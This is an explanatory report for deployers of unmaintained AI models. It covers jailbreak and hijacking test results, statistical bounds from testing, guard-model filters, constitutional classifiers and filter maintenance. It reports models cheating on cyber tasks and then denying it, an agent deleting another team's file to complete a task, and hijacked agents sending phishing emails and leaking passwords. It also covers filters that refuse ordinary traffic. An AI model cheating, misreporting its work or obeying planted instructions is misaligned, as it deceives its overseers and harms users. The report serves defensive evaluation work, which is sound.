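Graders should check what the model did rather than rely on its own account. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on a set of cyber tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and most denied it when asked. An old chatbot probably won't cheat so cleverly, but it may well tell a tenant that it has opened a repair request when the log shows none.

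Most teams can't grade a few hundred conversations by hand each time, so they often use a second model as the judge. But judges can give different results. In *MultiBreak*'s ten-attempt test, the success rate on every model was above 88 per cent according to one automated judge, but only at least 78 per cent according to the other. Staff should grade a sample of perhaps 100 answers and see how often the judge agrees with them. A judge whose weights the deployer can store is also better, because a hosted judge may be retired, and its replacement's scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

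A jailbroken model sometimes agrees to help and then produces nothing of value, so testers need to grade compliance and usefulness separately. For this reason, CAISI counted how many of the relevant details each answer contained. With GLM-5.2, the best public jailbreak tended to make the model's answers to malicious cyber requests less detailed.

The results then become the baseline for every later test. The deployer should keep the exact prompts, answers and grades, together with the hashes of the weights, the versions of the runtime and judge, and the settings. Without these records, nobody can tell next year whether a new failure comes from the model, the software or the grading. The same cases can also be used to compare the model with a possible successor.

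### What tests of open-weight models have found

In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran the weights locally instead of using the vendors' services, so the DeepSeek results are close to what a deployer with the files would get. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

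When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards in 98 to 100 per cent of tests in every area covered, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

GLM-5.2 did much better in some respects. CAISI tested whether it could be hijacked into four malicious tasks through emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of task and route, CAISI picked the best of 31 public attacks on one set of cases and then scored it on another. None of the chosen attacks succeeded. The model also refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when working as an agent on ten tasks that involved building software exploits. A deployer who had only tested it with chat messages would have concluded that it was cautious about hacking. *UK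 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, didn't prevent this kind of work either.

The GLM-5.2 report compares GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 with American models under different conditions. For the safety tests, CAISI left the American vendors' filters on but added none to the other three models, because a deployer who hosts them gets no filters. Some of the gap in results may therefore come from the filters rather than the training.

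The evidence on whether older models resist attacks less well is mixed. CAISI named R1-0528, from May 2025, as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, although one of the others, V3.1, came out about three months later. A jailbreak that worked on V4-Pro's predecessor still worked on V4-Pro, a year after R1-0528. But Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, resisted known hijacking attacks significantly better than the version before it. Published jailbreaks accumulate over time, but the effort a developer puts into safety seems to matter at least as much as the release date, so age alone is a poor guide to how well a model will resist attacks.

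### Why another model's results won't do

Deployers take a risk if they save time by relying on published results for a similar model instead of running their own tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows why. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case where an agent had to free space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

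The cheating rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The four open-weight models scored between 16.6 and 44.1 per cent. Closely related models also differed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released within the same month, at 18.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, though the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

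A model's score on one benchmark does not predict its score on another. The newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting planted instructions, despite middling results on cheating. In the same test of planted instructions, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan concentrates on new releases, so most orphaned models are unlikely to have an entry.

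### What a clean result proves

Suppose the housing association runs 300 test cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1 per cent this comes to about 0.05. The association can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. In general, the upper bound after *n* clean trials is the value of *p* that solves

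(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Independent trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10,000 similar messages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A bound of 1 per cent is not very reassuring for a busy service, or for a fault as serious as revealing someone's debts. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. Running 30 prompts ten times each doesn't count as 300 independent trials, because repeated runs of the same prompt often give the same result. UK AISI's open-source tool optstop saves some of the expense by continuing to test only where the results are not yet precise enough.

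The bound also covers only messages like the ones in the test. If the cases are a random sample of last month's traffic, it applies to ordinary tenants as long as they keep writing similar messages. It doesn't apply to an attacker, who looks for messages that cause failures.

CAISI and UK AISI measured how much a search for new hijacking attacks could raise the success rate against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The team then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some user tasks and scoring them on others, and the best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three environments they weren't designed for. The model's resistance to old attacks was therefore little evidence that it would resist new ones.

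Even an attacker whose methods never improve can keep trying. At a failure rate of 1 per cent per attempt, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice attempts aren't independent. When CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the figure would have been almost 100, so some tasks must have been far harder to carry out than others. The deployer should therefore record results for each harm separately, since an average can hide a high failure rate on the task that would do the most damage.

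Public contests show the same thing on a larger scale. In spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or in only 3.4 per cent of attempts (Gray Swan, 2025). But The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* adds that every system failed at least once. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, attackers succeeded in 2.8 per cent of 5.7 million attempts, and about three-quarters of the 4,508 participants never broke anything. The average success rate hides the persistent and skilled minority who pose the danger.

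For attacks, the effort needed to succeed is a more useful measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. For two of the four leading models it tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimate was under $300. A small deployer could give a capable tester two days and a list of harmful outputs, and record how long each one took to produce. If the tester fails, the deployer can conclude only that this person couldn't do it in two days.

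### Faults that need no attacker

An orphaned model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff, which Meta gives as December 2023 for Llama 3.1. In October 2025, the UK Parliament passed the Renters' Rights Act, which abolishes "no-fault" evictions in England, so Llama 3.1 can't have learned from its training that the ban became law. If a tenant asks about eviction, the model may describe the old rules with no sign of doubt. Similarly, a model that helps programmers may recommend software versions in which people have since found security holes.

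Tests for outdated knowledge need a list of questions whose answers have changed since the training data ended, with the current answer to each and the date someone last checked it. It helps to ask each question twice, once alone and once with the current document in the prompt. If the model answers correctly only with the document, the deployer can supply such documents routinely. If it gives the old answer even with the document, it isn't safe to use for that subject.

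A model's users can also change, and its answers can depend heavily on their language. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official position. The answers matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. If a company tested the model in English and later opened its service to Chinese speakers, the new users would get noticeably different answers even though the model had not changed.

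As a simple check, the deployer can sort 200 random messages each month into the test set's categories. If a growing number fit none of them, or are in a language the tests don't cover, usage no longer matches the conditions under which the baseline was measured. The deployer should then write new test cases from those messages and run them, because the 1 per cent bound doesn't apply to the service until it has.

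### How often to repeat the tests

Running the same cases on the same weights and software mostly gives the same results, so it makes sense to split the tests into two sets. A fixed set shows whether a runtime update has altered the model's behaviour. A fresh set, with recent messages and newly published attacks, shows whether the unchanged model now faces something it can't handle.

There is no agreed interval for these tests. UK AISI examines leading systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and a deployer whose model is no longer maintained has at least as much reason to keep testing. For a public chatbot, or any model that can act on outside text, a reasonable schedule is a full round of tests before the deployer relies on it and another every three months. Once a year is probably enough for a model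 that only sorts a company's own invoices.

Some events should prompt an extra round without waiting for the next date:

- a change to the runtime, the compression, the prompt or the judge
- further fine-tuning, even on harmless data
- a new tool, data source, language or group of users
- a newly published jailbreak for the model or one of its relatives
- a serious complaint or incident

Small differences between rounds are often due to chance. If one fresh set of 300 cases produces 6 failures and the next produces 12, the deployer should run more cases before concluding that the failure rate has risen. But it should act on a serious failure without waiting for more results. If the chatbot reveals one tenant's arrears to another in a test, the association should cut off the chatbot's access to those records the same day.

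## Input and output filters in place of retraining

Testing can reveal an unmaintained model's errors, but it doesn't fix them. Few deployers can retrain the model, so most put filters around it instead. Filters can block harmful requests and answers, but they can't make the model better at answering.

### How a request passes through the filters

Suppose a tenant uploads a letter to the housing association's chatbot and asks when she has to leave her flat. Her message and the letter go first to an input filter, which returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. The filter has to check both because an attacker could have planted instructions in either. If both pass, the model writes an answer. An output filter then checks the answer, and the tenant sees it only if it passes.

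When a filter flags something, the simplest response is to block it and show the user a fixed refusal. This suits requests that the service should never fulfil, such as a request for details of another tenant's arrears. Another option is to rewrite the answer, which keeps the useful part. The software might delete a neighbour's phone number, or prompt the model again with an extra instruction, and the new version must then pass the output filter too. Referring the case to a member of staff costs the most, but is better when a refusal would do harm. For example, a tenant who is refused help with an eviction notice may miss her deadline to appeal.

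Filters for harmful content do little to catch outdated answers, because a wrong appeal deadline contains nothing hateful or dangerous. The association can instead write a rule that sends every eviction question to its staff, whatever the model would have answered.

Each check also takes time. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, give the total delay as

delay = T(input filter) + T(model) + T(output filter) + 2 × T(network)

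where the network term applies if the filters run as separate services. They cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. Nobody would notice the fastest of these, but two filters at the slow end would add almost three seconds to every answer.

The wait is more noticeable in a chatbot that displays its answer word by word, because a filter that needs the complete answer holds all of it back. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an output filter that updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a limit. But the user has already read whatever came before the cut. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, harmful information appeared before the cut in 1.17 per cent of cases.

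### Four kinds of filter

The oldest filters are fixed rules, such as lists of banned words or patterns that match bank account numbers. Trained guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, are language models fine-tuned to sort text into set categories of harm. A policy-reading guard receives the deployer's own written rules along with each message. A deployer can also prompt a general model, such as GPT-5.2, to judge whether a text is acceptable.

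| Kind of filter | Accuracy | Delay | Running cost | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | High for text with a fixed form, poor for reworded text | Negligible | Almost nothing | Edit the rule |
| Trained guard model | High on familiar material, erratic on new kinds | From a few milliseconds to over a second | Part or all of a graphics processor | Move the threshold, or retrain |
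| Policy-reading guard | Good on policies like those in its training | Similar, and longer for a long policy | Similar, plus the cost of reading the policy each time | Edit the policy |
| General model as judge | Fairly steady across different tasks | Usually the longest | Usually the highest | Edit the prompt |

Rules are the best choice for anything with a fixed form. Detecting most other harms requires a model that can interpret the text, and public guards may not cover the harm in question. *SafePyramid (2026)*, a test set for guards that read a policy, notes that guards with predefined categories are less suited to an organisation's own rules. For example, a public guard is unlikely to have a category for promising a tenant a repair date, but a deployer can forbid this with one sentence in a policy.

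Whether a specialised filter beats a general judge depends on how much training data the deployer has. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained filters with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a judge with instructions alone, with a request to reason step by step, or with 32 worked examples. The trained filters blocked the most jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals and cost the least to run. But they covered one narrow subject, chemical weapons, and were trained on a large amount of data made for it. Using a hosted judge would also send tenants' messages to an outside company.

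Adding safety instructions to the model's prompt is cheaper than any filter. *GuardianAgentBench (2026)* compared such instructions with external guardrails on six models working as agents. The guardrails helped every model more, by 2.8 to 7.7 points on the benchmark. The instructions did almost nothing for the strongest models and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score, but they raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points. An older model may well respond more like DeepSeek-V3.2, so its deployer has good reason to try both instructions and a filter.

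### Ten guard models on unfamiliar prompts

A guard model's published scores can poorly predict how well it handles new attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new, many of them harmful requests worded like ordinary professional questions. All the prompts were in English, and each guard received each prompt once, with no earlier conversation. Accuracy is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a guard classified correctly. The table shows six of the ten guards.

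| Guard model | Accuracy on 1,300 public prompts | Accuracy on 145 novel prompts | Change in points | Harmful prompts caught, both sets | Harmless prompts passed, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26.2 | 21.8% | 97.3% |
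| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 | 49.9% | 65.7% |

With only 145 novel prompts, each score in that column has a margin of error of about 8.2 points. Qwen3Guard's drop is far too large to be chance, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's drop might be chance. The Granite model's drop is small mainly because it did badly on the public prompts to begin with. This casts doubt on Young's suggestion that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where a deployer expects new attacks. The larger Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B did about as well as the 5B model on the novel prompts and much better on the public ones, and it let through far more of the harmless messages.

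The two sets also differ in how many harmless prompts they contain, about 500 in the public set and only 10 in the novel one, so a guard that lets almost everything through scores higher on the public set. A rough calculation from Young's totals shows how each guard did on harmful prompts alone. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22 per cent of the public ones and 19 per cent of the novel ones, so most of its 26-point drop comes from the difference in harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard caught about 91 per cent of the public ones and 30 per cent of the novel ones, so its drop reflects worse detection of novel harmful prompts.

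Young thinks Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The novel prompts may have been harder. They also came from the study itself, so they may have favoured the kinds of attack Young expected to succeed. Whatever the cause, deployers should include some unpublished prompts in their test sets.

Some guards answered prompts instead of classifying them. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6 per cent of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1 per cent, and their answers sometimes contained harmful material. The software around a guard should therefore accept only the expected verdicts, treat anything else as a flag, and never show the guard's own text to a user. The Granite model explicitly cleared only 12.5 per cent of harmful prompts, so this rule would stop the other 87.5 per cent, but it would also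 stop about a third of the harmless ones.

Size was a poor guide to quality. Llama Guard 3 1B was more accurate than the 8B version, although it flagged or failed to classify 36 per cent of the harmless prompts, so some of its advantage came from being stricter. But Sharma and colleagues trained the same kind of filter at five sizes and found that larger ones did consistently better. The wording of the guard's instructions can also matter. Across seven wordings of the instructions, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 per cent, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point.

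### How 2026 results change the ranking

Qwen3Guard has lost its lead on public benchmarks to the guard introduced in *YuFeng-XGuard (2026)*, whose 8-billion-parameter version had the highest average F1 score for both prompts and responses. Young's results are a reason not to read too much into this, and so is another finding in the same paper. Besides safe and unsafe, Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the deployer can treat as safe (the loose setting) or unsafe (the strict setting, which *PGuard (2026)* used). On prompts from one multilingual benchmark, the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 41.7 on the loose setting and 75.5 on the strict one, though the loose setting did slightly better on responses. Choosing the right setting can therefore matter more than choosing the top-ranked guard.

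The ranking changes much more when the text isn't an ordinary chat message. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guards on ATBench, which contains logs of agents doing long tasks, and on PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, where the guard has to apply a written policy. They also trained a small guard, UniGuard, on examples that presented the same case as a prompt, a response, a conversation and an agent's log. The figures below are F1 scores.

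| Guard | Kind | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Trained on chat | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Trained on chat | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Trained on agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy-reading | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard | Policy-reading | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General judge | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
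| GPT-5.2 | General judge | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | Trained on several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

Most of the specialised guards did well on the kind of text they were built for and badly on at least one other kind. PolicyGuard, for example, had the best score on PolicyGuardBench but missed nearly all the harmful agent logs. The general judges had no such failures, and GPT-5.2 came first or second on every test. UniGuard came close to GPT-5.2 on two of the three tests, and with only 600 million parameters it can run on modest hardware. It also kept its base model's accuracy on ordinary prompts and responses.

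F1 scores in the sixties are less impressive than they look, because a filter that flags everything scores 67 on a test set where half the items are harmful. The comparison still shows that an association whose chatbot can cancel repairs shouldn't judge a guard by its results on chat messages.

A guard's confidence scores can mislead, just as its verdicts can. Every public guard in the comparison was badly miscalibrated on at least one unfamiliar format, with its confidence differing from its accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on average. This matters when the software uses the confidence score to decide which cases to refer to a person. With better calibration, UniGuard could settle 73 to 78 per cent of cases itself, compared with 34 to 42 per cent without. About a quarter of cases would still need another check, and on a busy service a stronger model would have to do it because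 staff couldn't read them all.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has run the strongest test of protecting a model without retraining it. It built filters called constitutional classifiers to keep its Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. Each filter is a language model fine-tuned on examples that other models wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. Anthropic varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles.

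Sharma and colleagues first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for their prototype, meaning a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours trying (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

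Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a revised version with smaller filters and a much longer list of permitted subjects. Claude alone blocked 14 per cent of automated attacks, while Claude with the filters blocked more than 95 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The filters increased computation by 23.7 per cent.

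The team also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of the participants' attacks. These succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against the normal, safety-trained one. An input filter cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding an output filter cut it to 0.5 per cent. Nearly all the protection came from the filters, which is encouraging for anyone with an old, poorly trained model. However, the sample isn't typical of attacks in general. Participants had often softened their questions to get past the filters, which probably explains why even the model without safety training gave so few harmful answers.

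In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model protected by filters to the public for a week, and some 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic didn't change the filters during the week, so of all the tests, this one is closest to the situation of a deployer who installs a filter and leaves it alone. The test was harder on the filters than real life in one respect, because participants could check immediately whether an answer was detailed enough to count, which a real attacker can't do.

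*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version, which checks each answer together with the question that produced it, because an answer that looks innocent alone may be plainly harmful beside its question. To save computing, a small probe on the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger filter. A flag from the probe only triggers this closer check, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying users.

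Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the filtering system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Anthropic estimates that using it on Claude Opus 4 would take roughly 1 per cent more computing. Testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's headline figure suggests. It reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, and two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The evidence that the final design is more secure is also thin. Testers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, they would find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and would have about a 12 per cent chance of finding one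 or none. The saving in computing is much better established. The final system needed 3.5 per cent as much as the older filters.

Many published defences have failed once attackers adapted to them. UK AISI reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had also succeeded against constitutional classifiers.

### What an ordinary deployer can reproduce

A small team can copy much of this design. It can write its own constitution, and it should put as much effort into the permitted subjects as the forbidden ones, because Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting false refusals. It can then have a model write the training examples. Many models refuse to write harmful ones, so Pham and colleagues used a model without safety training. They built UniGuard's training set from only 1,000 base cases. Sharma and colleagues advise removing refusals and off-topic text from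 the examples because both make the filter worse.

A deployer can also easily copy the practice of judging question and answer together, which Cunningham and colleagues did with their existing input filter and no special training. To save compute, the deployer can screen everything with a small guard model and use a larger one to check only what the small one flags. Since it has the model's weights, it could even train a probe on the model's activations.

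The low refusal rates are harder to match. Ordinary users seldom mention nerve agents, so Anthropic's filters can easily distinguish most traffic from the material they are meant to block. Even so, Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false refusals on chemistry questions. The housing association wants to stop leaks of personal details in a service where nearly every message includes a name, an address or a sum of money. Its filter would have to make finer distinctions and would probably raise more false alarms.

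Anthropic's 23.7 per cent added cost also reflects a small, cheap model guarding a larger, more expensive one. If the association puts an 8-billion-parameter guard beside an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, both have to process every message, and the guard's share of the bill is far higher.

An ordinary deployer cannot pay for thousands of hours of attacks, but it can test whether the filter is connected properly. In Anthropic's prototype, an error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. For a time this looked like a universal jailbreak, though the filter had worked. A deployer can check for the same error by sending a request that the filter is known to flag and looking at exactly what appears on the user's screen.

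### False alarms and the choice of threshold

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which only 0.1 per cent are harmful. A filter that catches 90 per cent of harmful requests and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones gives these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

About 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms. If staff spend a minute on each flag, they need about 18 hours to find the 90 harmful requests. If the software blocks every flagged request instead, it refuses 999 legitimate ones.

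With the same catch rate, a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent would produce about 50 false alarms, and most flags would be correct. Qwen3Guard's rate in Young's test, 8.8 per cent, would produce about 8,800 false alarms, and only one flag in a hundred would be correct. For a public service, halving the false positive rate is often more useful than catching a few more harmful requests.

Most guards give a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms. If the score *p* were a true probability of harm, the best threshold would depend only on the cost of each mistake. Flagging would be worthwhile when

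*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the deployer should flag anything with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being harmful. A false alarm does less harm when it leads to a quick check by staff than when it leads to a refusal, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for referring a request to staff and a higher one for blocking it.

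Since a guard's scores are often badly calibrated, counting real messages is more reliable than the formula. The association could score 10,000 past messages and set the threshold so that the filter flags 100 of them, a flag rate of 1 per cent. Staff should read those 100, since some may be harmful. The association can then run its harmful test cases to see how many the filter catches at that threshold. It should check both figures on messages not used to choose the threshold, as *PGuard* did by setting its thresholds on a separate sample.

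Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, one for each filter, and kept the pair that blocked the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. The limits were an extra 0.5 per cent on ordinary conversations of several turns, 5 per cent on single questions, and an extra 5 per cent on harmless questions that sound harmful. A deployer should set its own limits before it looks at how many jailbreaks the filters block, or it will be tempted to accept more false alarms than its users will tolerate.

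A published F1 score measures a guard's performance at one threshold, which may not be the one a deployer needs. *Safety Reconstructed (2026)* therefore also reports a measure that averages over all thresholds and a separate test for over-blocking. The averaged measure is more useful for shortlisting guards, but a guard with a good average can still do badly at the very low false positive rates that a busy service needs.

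### Why two filters can miss the same cases

Deployers often add another filter in the hope that it will catch what gets past the existing one. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an input filter misses 10 per cent of harmful requests, and an output filter misses 20 per cent of them when it works alone. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(input filter misses) × P(output filter misses, given that the input filter missed)

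If an input filter misses 10 per cent of attacks, an output filter misses 20 per cent, and their misses are independent, then 2 per cent of attacks get past both (0.10 × 0.20). But if the same kinds of wording defeat both filters, the output filter might miss half of what the input filter missed, and 5 per cent would get through (0.10 × 0.50). The output filter's overall miss rate is 20 per cent in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

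Guards tend to fail together. In Young's test, 291 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten guards. If each guard had made its errors independently, at its own rates for harmful and harmless prompts, the number would have been about 140. Stacking two of these guards is therefore likely to give less protection than their separate miss rates suggest.

Filters that work in different ways share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining two similar filters helped only modestly, while combining one of them with a probe helped much more because their errors were more independent. A deployer can get some of the same benefit by choosing guards from different developers, or by pairing a guard with a fixed rule for account numbers. Checking the output as well as the input also helps. In Anthropic's sample of attacks, adding the output filter stopped three-quarters of the attacks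 that had succeeded against the input filter alone.

Each extra filter also adds false alarms. If two filters each flag 1 per cent of harmless requests, and the software blocks anything that either one flags, the false positive rate can rise to almost 2 per cent. Blocking only what both flag would cut the false alarms, but a harmful request would then get through if either filter missed it. If the filters miss 10 and 20 per cent of harmful requests, 28 per cent would get through if the misses are independent, and 25 per cent if both filters miss the same 5 per cent. A two-stage system has a similar weakness because the larger filter never checks what the smaller one passes, so the smaller filter needs a low threshold for flagging requests.

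To measure the overlap, a deployer can run each filter separately on the same harmful test cases and count the cases that both miss. Suppose the input filter misses 20 of 200 cases and the output filter misses 40. If their errors were independent, about 4 cases would get past both. If the count is closer to 10, the deployer should look at what those cases have in common, and may do better to replace one filter than to add another.

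## Keeping the filters up to date

A filter's weights are fixed, like those of the model it protects, so it also becomes less effective as people invent new attacks. Several of the filters in Young's test already did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. Adding a filter therefore moves the maintenance to a smaller model. This helps, because a deployer can retrain a filter of one or two billion parameters on a single server, but someone still has to find what the filter misses and retrain it.

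### When the filter loses its vendor

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores text for toxicity and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and customers will get no direct help migrating.

Perspective was hard to rely on even while it was running. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an earlier version. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. The new scores may have been more accurate, but a deployer with a fixed threshold would have started blocking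 far fewer messages without knowing why.

Microsoft has given its customers more help. It deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027 in favour of Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the new service covers several languages, while the old classifiers support only English, but that the new service has no built-in list of banned terms. A customer that relied on the old list has to write its own, and choose and test its thresholds again.

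As with a judge model, it is safer to choose a filter whose weights the deployer can store. A stored filter will keep running, but it becomes an unmaintained model too. A deployer with a hosted filter should run its test cases through the service before it closes and save the scores. Hartmann and colleagues did this for Perspective, publishing its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

### How Sangfor updates its filter

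Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, sells a filter with 1.7 billion parameters and has updated it through a largely automated process since April 2026. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe each step in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*.

The process deals with two kinds of harmful requests that the filter misses. New jailbreaks disguise a familiar request in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese or a system of equations. Requests in new categories of harm are written in ordinary language, but concern a subject the filter wasn't trained on. Sangfor's security staff find new jailbreaks through their own attack exercises, customers' reports, research papers and online forums. Customers report most of the new categories. A bank, for example, might notice that the filter lets through requests for help with gambling.

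To find categories that nobody has reported, Sangfor's software gives each message a novelty score. An embedding model first converts the message *x* into a list of numbers, φ(*x*), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then finds the *k* training examples closest to the message and averages their distances from it:

s(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x′*))]

The sum covers the *k* nearest training examples *x′*, and Sangfor sets *k* to 10. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as the texts become less alike. If a message's ten nearest examples have an average cosine of 0.9, its novelty score is 0.1. If the average is 0.6, the score is 0.4, and the training data probably contained little like that message.

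Sangfor also scores every training example against the rest of the training data and uses the 99th percentile of those scores as its threshold. Even if live traffic looked exactly like the training data, about 1,000 of every 100,000 messages would exceed the threshold. The software therefore groups the messages above the threshold by similarity and passes on only groups of at least 30.

Staff then decide whether a group represents a new harm, a harmless change in how people use the service, or noise. Ming and colleagues keep this step manual because that makes the system harder for attackers to mislead. For each confirmed threat, staff prepare at least 30 examples and describe the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. For gambling, a request counts as harmful if it helps or encourages someone to gamble, but not if it only discusses or discourages gambling.

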